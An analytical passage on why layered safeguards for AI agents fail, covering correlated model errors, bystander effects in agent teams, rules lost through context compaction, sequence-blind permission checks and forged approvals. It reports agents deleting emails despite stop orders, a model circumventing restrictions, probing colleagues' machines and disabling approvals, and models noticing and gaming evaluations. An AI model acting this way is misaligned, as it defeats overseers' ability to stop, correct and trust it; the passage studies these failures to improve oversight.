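Many operators now use one AI model to check another, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When models graded other models, they inflated the scores of those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

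*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two safeguards each failed 10 percent of the time and their failures were that strongly correlated, they would fail together about 8 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5 percent), even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent.

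None of these studies measured whether a second model would stop a dangerous command. Recognizing a bad action can be easier than avoiding one, especially if the second model has information the agent lacked, such as a list of the databases customers depend on. Without such information, the second model will probably draw the same wrong conclusion from the same misleading file name.

### Sagan's argument that more safeguards can mean less safety

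An extra safeguard is less useful than it looks when it can fail from the same cause as the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that an extra safeguard can leave a system less safe than before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the usual response at US nuclear facilities was to add guards. Sagan warned that this could backfire through shared failures, shirking, and what he called overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected.

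Sagan points out that each added component can cause accidents of its own. Farnam Street reprints his example of aircraft engines, in which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on 10 percent of flights and that the plane can fly on one. A plane with one engine then crashes on 10 percent of flights, a plane with two on 8.2 percent, and a plane with three on 11.5 percent. The third engine adds more risk of fire than it removes by serving as a spare. Two engines are also best at much lower failure rates, and Sagan notes that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because a new guard may secretly work for the attackers.

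This part of the argument applies to software almost unchanged, but only for safeguards that can do damage themselves. A program that can only read an agent's log and raise an alarm can't delete anything, so adding one is unlikely to add much risk. A cleanup agent with permission to delete files, or a backup tool that holds the password to every database, is more like the third engine. An operator who adds one should count the new ways it could cause a loss as well as the errors it would catch.

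Shirking means that people work less carefully because they expect others to make up for it. Engineers can ignore this when they add a spare pump, but guards know about each other. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, examines the assumptions behind this claim. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent, and six stop none.

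Bunn showed that this collapse depends on each added guard subtracting a fixed amount from the others' effectiveness. If each one instead reduces it by 15 percent of its current value, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. At 5 percent, overall effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any force of realistic size. Bunn also pointed out that guards who expect to win may be less likely to run away, so extra guards could make each one more effective. Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects are. For agents, adding a reviewer could likewise help a lot, help a little or do harm, depending on how much everyone else relaxes, which has to be measured.

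Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the rocket booster, with the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that cold weather would affect the first seal. Four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold weakened both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead argues that NASA had gradually come to accept more risk as normal and that the managers were following its rules. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, so *Challenger* is only moderate evidence for overcompensation, but it is a very clear case of people treating two safeguards as independent when one cause could defeat both.

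Overcompensation is the part of Sagan's argument closest to the assurance. An agent that takes more risk because it believes in other safeguards isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the worked example, it is right to skip a $100 pause when both safeguards exist and the expected loss is $40. The problem arises when the safeguards are weaker than it believes. *How a System Backfires* reports a similar result from Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of guards. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system with little margin if a shared failure occurred. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what follows from them but isn't independent evidence for them. Ghaffarzadegan also summarizes other critics, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy or doubted that guards are redundant at all, since one guard often can't do the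 whole job.

### The bystander experiments

The best-known evidence for shirking comes from experiments on bystanders. These began after a newspaper reported that 38 people had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account that later research questions. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that each witness had done less because of the others. They put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students couldn't find out whether anyone else had reacted.

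Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they alone could hear the seizure reported it before the voice cut out, about two minutes into the victim's last speech. The figure was 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent among those who thought four others were. The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that most of them were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended.

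For an operator with several safeguards, the important number is the chance that at least one of them works. If *n* people each help with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the experiment's figures, that chance is 85 percent for one bystander, 86 percent for two and 84 percent for five. If each of the five had been as likely to help as a lone bystander, at least one would have helped more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the drop in each person's likelihood of helping canceled out the whole advantage of having more people. Help also came later in the larger group, and Darley and Latané estimated that after 45 seconds a victim had about an even chance of help from a single bystander and none from a group of five.

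These percentages come from only 52 students, 13 of them in the largest group, but later work supports the basic finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognize more quickly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and interprets the same analysis as showing that the presence of others can make someone more likely to step in in violent situations.

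Outside the laboratory, having more bystanders seems to make help more likely. In *Would I be Helped*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1. This is consistent with the experiments because most individuals still did nothing. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Unlike the students in the experiments, though, these bystanders could see one another and whether anyone had acted yet. Most agents are in a position closer to the students', since they know little about what a reviewer or a monitoring system is doing.

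### Whether agents behave like bystanders

An agent has no obvious counterpart to the students' fear of embarrassment, but it can still reason that somebody else is probably dealing with a problem, and it may have learned to stay within its assigned task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects by giving the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating more patients saves lives but costs more, and the researchers set the safety and cost targets so that no program could meet both.

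With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Two other models had gaps of about 35 points, and the two least capable had gaps of 5 points or less. Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Differences in those behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. It worked best to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and to give every agent a written statement of the safety requirements.

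The result resembles the bystander experiments but may have a different cause. The programmers each received one piece of the job, so they had less reason to run the whole program even if they felt fully responsible for it. On another task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the same behaviors explained less of it. All the models were Anthropic's.

A second experiment isolates social influence better but is a less direct test of responsibility. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated peers had already agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. With two such peers, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 on one set of problems fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. The experiment tested conformity to a false claim, whereas an agent relying on the assurance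 has been told only that someone else will check.

Agents in teams sometimes leave problems to others, but it is uncertain how much less careful a single agent becomes when it believes a reviewer will check its work. The effect could matter a great deal if the agent and the reviewer each rely on the other. Suppose, in the worked example, that this raises the agent's error rate from 2 to 4 percent and lowers the share of errors the reviewer catches from 90 to 60 percent. The expected loss then rises from $40 to $320, even though every safeguard is still in place.

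### The cost of assuming the worst

The most serious objection is that agents that always assumed the worst would get very little done. If every pause costs $100, an agent that pauses before each of 1,000 tool calls spends $100,000, as much as the disaster in the example would cost. Much of that cost would fall on people who have good safeguards and gain almost nothing from the pauses. Frequent questions would also add to approval fatigue. An agent that believes everything depends on it may also take the initiative outside its assigned task, which Srinivasan and colleagues note can cause harm too.

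This is a good argument against assuming the worst, which the calculation doesn't require. In the example, an agent certain that it had no safeguards would pause for any possible loss above $5,000, while an agent with 95 percent credence in the assurance would pause only above about $72,500. Few actions put nearly that much at risk. Even pausing before every irreversible action, about 8 of the agent's 1,000 tool calls at the rate in Anthropic's sample, would cost $800, compared with $100,000 for pausing before all 1,000. Some precautions are also much cheaper than asking a person. If looking up which database a command affects would remove the risk for less than $40, the agent should do it even when it is certain that both safeguards exist.

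The objection is still partly right because a real agent has to guess the numbers. If it guessed a 10 percent chance of error instead of 2 percent, it would start pausing at about $14,500 instead of $72,500, and would interrupt people over many actions it should have taken without asking.

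## Why long action chains weaken the remaining safeguards

The calculation so far covers one action at a time. An agent that works toward one goal for hours takes hundreds of actions, which gives its safeguards more mistakes to catch. The safeguards may also weaken along the way, because the agent can lose an instruction that a safeguard depends on, and a check on individual actions can miss their combined effect.

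### Errors accumulate

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake at one step in a thousand, and each step is independent of the others. The chance that a chain of *n* steps contains at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one mistake over 500 steps is about 39 percent. If a safeguard catches 90 percent of mistakes as they occur, only one step in ten thousand produces an uncaught mistake, and the chance of at least one uncaught mistake over 500 steps falls to about 5 percent.

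| Steps | At least one mistake | At least one uncaught mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

A chain ten times as long therefore uses up the whole benefit of a safeguard that catches nine mistakes in ten.

The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and researchers more often report rates per run than per step. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The researchers chose situations known to encourage overstepping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

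Real mistakes aren't independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent mistakes a live database for a disposable one, every later command that relies on this belief is also wrong. At one mistake per thousand steps, a 500-step chain contains half a mistake on average. If mistakes come in groups of five, only about 10 percent of chains contain any, but each of those contains at least five. The simple formula, which assumes independence, therefore overstates how often a chain goes wrong and understates how badly. A reviewer who notices the false belief can prevent all five mistakes, but one who shares it will probably approve them.

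Success and failure also depend heavily on the task. METR, which tests what AI models can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Some chains fail because the agent can't do the task, and a second attempt is then little help.

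Agents also correct themselves. An agent that finds and fixes 90 percent of its own mistakes has the same effect as a safeguard that catches 90 percent, provided it fixes them before anything irreversible happens. The agent that emptied a live database in July 2026 checked for damage within minutes, but the data was already gone.

At the rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a 500-step chain would include about four irreversible actions. If none of the four relied on earlier steps, the chance that at least one was a mistake would be about 0.4 percent. If the last one came at the end of the chain and relied on every earlier step, the chance that it rested on a mistake would be about 39 percent. Most real chains presumably fall between these figures, and an agent could narrow the range by rechecking what an irreversible step depends on.

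### Longer tasks and time without supervision

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

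The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tried, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

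Longer horizons mean agents make fewer mistakes per hour of work that cause a task to fail. But these horizons are measured at 50 percent success, which is a low standard for work that nobody will check. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This is a rough guess, since METR doesn't measure horizons at 99 percent, which would take many more tasks and very short ones. Failing a METR task also usually means producing something that doesn't work, and most such failures would do no damage.

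METR warns that a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 27-hour task would take a little over five hours, and a person might approve steps throughout. Conversely, an agent might work through a thousand separate one-hour problems unsupervised, and METR would still count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

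The horizon indicates how much work an operator could hand over at once, but the operator's settings determine how much of it the agent does before a person looks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that the interval between human checks largely determines what people can see, stop or undo. All 12 types of failure they identified occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the reach of the damage differed. In one high-autonomy case, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent. Incident reports rarely describe approval settings in detail, so the study could sort cases into only two broad levels of autonomy.

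### Instructions get lost

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window fills up with its instructions, its own messages and the results of its tool calls. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software usually asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent loses it unless someone repeats it or the agent can read it elsewhere.

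This apparently happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to." Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails.

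Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, all within about three minutes, but it kept deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation was that compaction had lost the instruction. That is probably right but incomplete, because a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after new orders to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed one. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. But her question had just repeated the rule, so the answer is weak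 evidence of what was in the agent's context window while it was deleting emails.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar case 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

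Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost it (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8 percent). When the researchers repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam. A distorted goal like this may be hard to correct by repeating one rule.

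Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17 percent of such rules on average, though those tests mostly used smaller models and inserted the rules into conversations artificially. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 percent of users' instructions survived the next summary in 44 real coding sessions. But the instructions that matter most for safety were lost more often. Summaries dropped 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6 percent of the requirements about what to build.

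Salle and colleagues suggest that the summary produced by compaction keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without its prohibitions. It can also reread its unfinished work in the project's files, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. In their benchmark tests, the two models with enough data and the largest context windows scored about the same whether compaction happened early or late. An operator who judges such an agent only by its finished work might therefore never notice that it has lost its prohibitions.

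Repeated summaries make the loss worse. On one programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one rule on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary starts from the previous one, so nothing restores a missing rule. About 36 percent of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas fewer than 3 percent would have if every summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first. One reason for this slower loss is that models differ greatly. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The missing rules did not cause the cheating in these runs, because it had started before the first summary.

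Models can also become less likely to follow instructions that are still in the context window. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research in which models obeyed prohibitions less as a conversation got longer, apparently because the rest of the text drew attention away from the prohibitions. OpenAI found that its models also remembered instructions less well on long runs. It trained a model to remember them and reports that this model stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures.

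Yue's rule was supposed to guarantee human review, but it only worked if the agent remembered one sentence. After the agent lost that sentence, Yue still believed she had a safeguard, and the agent had no reason to look for one. One remedy is to store such rules separately and add them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of them in tests by Wang and colleagues. A permission setting that blocks deletions until someone approves them is safer still, because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

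### Checks that look at one action at a time

A permission setting usually applies to each action separately. If an agent may spend up to $200 per purchase without asking, it can buy a hundred parts one at a time for $150 each and spend $15,000 without anyone's approval. It may do this simply because the job needs a hundred parts, without trying to avoid the limit.

OpenAI ran into a more serious version of this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two incidents from a limited trial among staff in which the model got around a technical restriction meant to stop it. In one, the model had been told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was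 working on called for submissions on GitHub, and it posted them there. In the other, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. OpenAI drew the broader lesson from the other case that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The model had openly described its purpose in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole session could have recognized that purpose. A model that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch this way.

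OpenAI paused access because its pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed this behavior. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. The monitor restores some of the oversight of the whole sequence that people lose when they approve steps one at a time.

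To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model looked around in other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

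OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The replay of these incidents is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI published no counts and had designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents. The model also didn't always attempt the same action when OpenAI replayed a situation. A harder test would use long tasks that weren't used to design the monitor.

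### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent can also start sub-agents and give each one part of the work. This can help with lost instructions because each sub-agent begins with an empty context window and the first agent's window fills more slowly. Salle and colleagues propose comparing this approach with compaction, but have not yet tested it.

The sub-agent, however, may know only what the first agent tells it. An assignment is a kind of summary, so it can lose the same things. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents' memory systems condensed their contents, they kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. For example, a note that a customer's address was for shipping only might be reduced to the address alone. These omissions led to unauthorized actions. Labeling each memory with how much authority its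 source had given eliminated them. These were tests of memory, so they only suggest what might happen when one agent briefs another.

Human review may not carry over from one agent session to the next either. In one of the cases that the safeguards missed in OpenAI's replay, the model started a second agent session with approvals switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. OpenAI rated the case low-severity, but a user who had set up approvals for the first session would not have had that protection in the second.

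Agents in a long chain may also each assume that another one checks the result. Suppose one sub-agent is asked to list the files that a project no longer uses, and another is asked to delete them. The first may expect the second to check each file before deleting it, while the second assumes the first has already done so. Both follow their instructions and report success to the agent that assigned the work, but neither has checked whether the files were in use.

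If two sub-agents each catch 90 percent of errors when they look, and their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. If each looks only half the time because it expects the other to look, each misses 55 percent and about 30 percent get past both, compared with 10 percent for a single sub-agent that always looks. The closest evidence that agents behave this way is the sepsis experiment with teams of Claude agents, but it couldn't separate a reduced sense of responsibility from the simpler effect of giving each agent only part of the job.

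Making one agent responsible for the final check would address both causes, provided that agent can see the files themselves and not just the other agents' reports. It also needs the user's original limits, because a time limit or agreed scope known only to the first agent doesn't restrain the others.

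## Whether an agent can tell that nobody is checking

If two sub-agents each rely on the other to check a list of files, the files may go unchecked. Either one could prevent this if it could see what the other was doing, but agents rarely have that much information about their safeguards. They have to infer from text whether a person is following the work, whether a monitor is running, and whether anyone will look at the result.

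### What an agent can see

An agent sees its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and whatever the tools return, so it can't see a review that happens later unless somebody mentions it. Suppose an accountant reviews each payment an agent prepares before the bank releases the money. The agent sees a message that its request went through, and it would see the same message if the money had left the account immediately.

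OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that when a business uses the model through the API, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether any user exists apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees. Some developers feed the model's output straight into another program, so an agent that ends its report with a warning can't count on a person reading it.

Providers have much the same problem. Anthropic can't reliably connect separate API requests into sessions, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered in its sample took place. When Claude classified those calls, it had roughly the same text an agent has, and it was wrong more often when it judged that a person was present than when it judged that no one was. If agents make the same mistakes, they can rely more on a conclusion that nobody is present than on a conclusion that somebody is,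 at least within the conversation itself.

An agent's context often contains no clue about whether anyone is checking its work. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model's context never mentioned whether there was an observer. A model in that position hasn't concluded that it is alone, because nothing prompted it to consider the question.

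### Ordinary cues

A scheduled start is one of the clearest cues. If a timer launches an agent at three o'clock every Sunday morning, probably nobody is watching when it begins. Several of the most autonomous groups of tool calls in Anthropic's sample appear to be scheduled, such as routine health checks on computer systems and automatic meeting reminders, both of which Anthropic scored as very low risk. But a scheduled start is weak evidence of whether somebody reads the results later.

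An operator's statement that a run is unattended is better evidence, because the operator normally knows. But it may be out of date, or a developer may have copied it from another project. *Explanatory Engagement* points out that a person told that no one is observing can reasonably doubt it, since an experimenter might say so even if someone were. The opposite statement, that a person reviews every action, probably deserves more doubt, because it describes a plan that can lapse without anyone editing the agent's instructions.

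Models react to being told whether they are monitored, but not necessarily because they reason about whether the statement is true. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models wrote differently when told they were monitored than when told they were isolated. A paraphrase of the statement that they were unmonitored led to writing in between. The study interprets this pattern as sensitivity to an audience, but some of the effect may come from the choice of words, because a model that had simply inferred that nobody was watching should have reacted about equally to both wordings.

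An approval step shows that something can block an action, but the reviewer may not be a person. Cursor, which makes the coding tool from the PocketOS case, describes an automated classifier that decides whether to allow or block an agent's actions. Only a small share of actions reach it, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing already cover many of the others. When Cursor ran the same test case repeatedly, the classifier sometimes allowed it six times and blocked it four. Cursor treated such cases as a sign of unclear rules and revised the rules, but an agent that received one approval couldn't tell that the same action might be blocked on the next attempt. The lack of an approval step doesn't show whether the operator trusts the agent with that action, is relying on backups, or never thought about it.

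Other cues suggest how much damage the agent could do, but not whether anyone would prevent it. Recent timestamps, customers' names and new orders that arrive while the agent is working suggest that a database is live. Their absence is weaker evidence that it isn't live, because a live database can be small, old or rarely used. A database's contents are better evidence than the environment's label. The PocketOS agent was working in an environment called staging when it deleted the production data.

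The most direct cue about whether a person is present is whether a question gets an answer.

### How much an unanswered question shows

Bayes' rule calculates the probability of a claim after new evidence from the claim's probability before the evidence, called the prior, and the probabilities of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

For the prior, an agent could start from Anthropic's finding that a person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of tool calls, which leaves 27 percent without one. Suppose the agent asks a question and gets no answer in ten minutes. The other two numbers here are invented. With no human present, a question goes unanswered 90 percent of the time, and an automatic reply accounts for the rest. With a human present, it goes unanswered 30 percent of the time, because people go to meetings and miss notifications. Then

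P(no human, given no answer) = (0.27 × 0.90) / (0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.30) = 0.243 / 0.462 ≈ 0.53

Out of a thousand such questions, 462 go unanswered. Nobody is there in 243 of those cases, and somebody is there but doesn't reply in the other 219. Silence therefore raises the agent's estimate of the probability that no human is present from 27 percent to only about 53 percent. A reply would be more informative, lowering the estimate from 27 percent to about 5 percent.

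The probability that no human is involved depends on the prior, which varies with the task. Anthropic found no human involvement in 13 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 33 percent on highly complex ones. After the same silence, the probability rises to about 31 percent for the simplest tasks and 60 percent for the highly complex ones. All these priors are probably too low, because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

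Asking a second question five minutes after the first adds almost nothing, because a person in a two-hour meeting would miss both for the same reason. If the second unanswered question were independent of the first, it would raise the agent's credence that nobody is checking to about 77 percent. Waiting until the meeting is over would be more informative. If a person who is present fails to answer within a whole day only 10 percent of the time, a day's silence after a single question also raises the credence to about 77 percent.

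None of this shows whether backups or filters exist. A company with good backups is about as likely to leave a question unanswered as one without them, so by Bayes' rule the agent's credence that backups exist should stay about the same. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no automated check would stop a particular mistake, and a 20 percent chance that nothing could undo it. If these are independent of each other and of whether anyone is there, the chance that the agent is the last line of defense was 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 2.7 percent, before it asked, and is about 5.3 percent after the silence. Checking the backups could change that figure far more than asking a second question, since finding no usable copy would multiply it by five.

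Even this calculation treats anyone present as a working safeguard, including a person who approves commands without reading them.

### Two ways to be wrong

In the earlier example of a possible $100,000 loss, wrongly assuming that both safeguards exist is about 32 times as expensive as wrongly assuming that both are missing. In the first case, the agent accepts an expected loss of $2,000 that a $100 pause would have removed, so the mistake costs $1,900. In the second, it spends $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, so the mistake costs $60. Because of this difference, the agent needed to be about 97 percent sure of the assurance before relying on it.

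For a possible loss of $10,000, the two errors cost $100 and $96, so the agent has no strong reason to prefer either. For a possible loss of $1,000, neither error costs anything, because pausing is never worth its cost. An agent that only renames files in a project under version control has little need to know whether anyone is checking.

Operators will also hear about the two errors at very different rates. People complain immediately about unneeded questions. When an agent relies on a missing safeguard, the action in the example still goes well 98 percent of the time, so operators usually hear nothing. An operator who adjusts an agent according to complaints will therefore tend to make the more serious error, relying on a missing safeguard, more common, and may not find out for months.

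### Forged cues

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can mislead it about what has been or will be checked. A web page or file could state that the security team has approved a transfer, or that a reviewer will check everything before it takes effect. The *Model Spec* gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it, so a model that follows this rule won't obey such a statement as an order. But it may still believe the statement and be less cautious than it should be.

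A forger can also make it look as if nobody is checking or as if actions have no consequences. A message like "This is a test copy and nothing here is real" could make an agent careless. "Nobody else will catch this, so you have to act now" could push a careful agent into a drastic step or make it stop useful work. The agent's own history is not fully secure either, because OpenAI, for example, lets developers send conversations containing assistant messages that the model never wrote. Developers have legitimate uses for this, but it makes a record of the agent requesting and receiving approval weak evidence by itself.

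*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a false approval during OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026. An agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and ran code that nobody had authorized.

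The researchers then tested six models on 24 tasks, with and without advice from another model acting as an outside adviser. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that repaired a security flaw. Without advice, they succeeded on about 71 percent of tasks. Malicious advice reduced this by about 41 percentage points, and honest advice raised it to about 91 percent. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

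When asked to rate the advised action, all six models gave malicious suggestions a negative score on average and honest ones a positive score. Robinson and colleagues built a program that uses these ratings to decide when to follow the advice, and performance under malicious advice recovered to about its original level. The models apparently had much of the information they needed but didn't use it unless prompted to assess the advice first. The adviser gave tips about the task and made no claims about oversight, so the size of the effect may differ for forged approvals. The agents' instructions also stated that the suggestions came from outside, which a competent forger would hide.

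An agent can partly protect itself against faked messages by considering who controls the channel they arrive through. An approval sent through the operator's approval tool is harder to fake than one in a downloaded file. But the operator can also be mistaken, as when testers told models they were in an isolated simulation while the models had access to the real internet.

### Suspecting a test

The cue that has changed most in recent models comes from the models themselves. It is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, published its latest findings on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*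 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and in this case it was being tested. The figure shows how readily the thought occurs to the model during a test, but not how often it occurs during ordinary work. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports similar growth in Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

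Anthropic checks both the model's writing and its internal states for signs that it believes it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't give the direction or size of the change in behavior, and both matter here.

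A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects somebody to read the transcript. It may also become less cautious, if it decides that its surroundings are simulated and nothing it does can hurt anyone.

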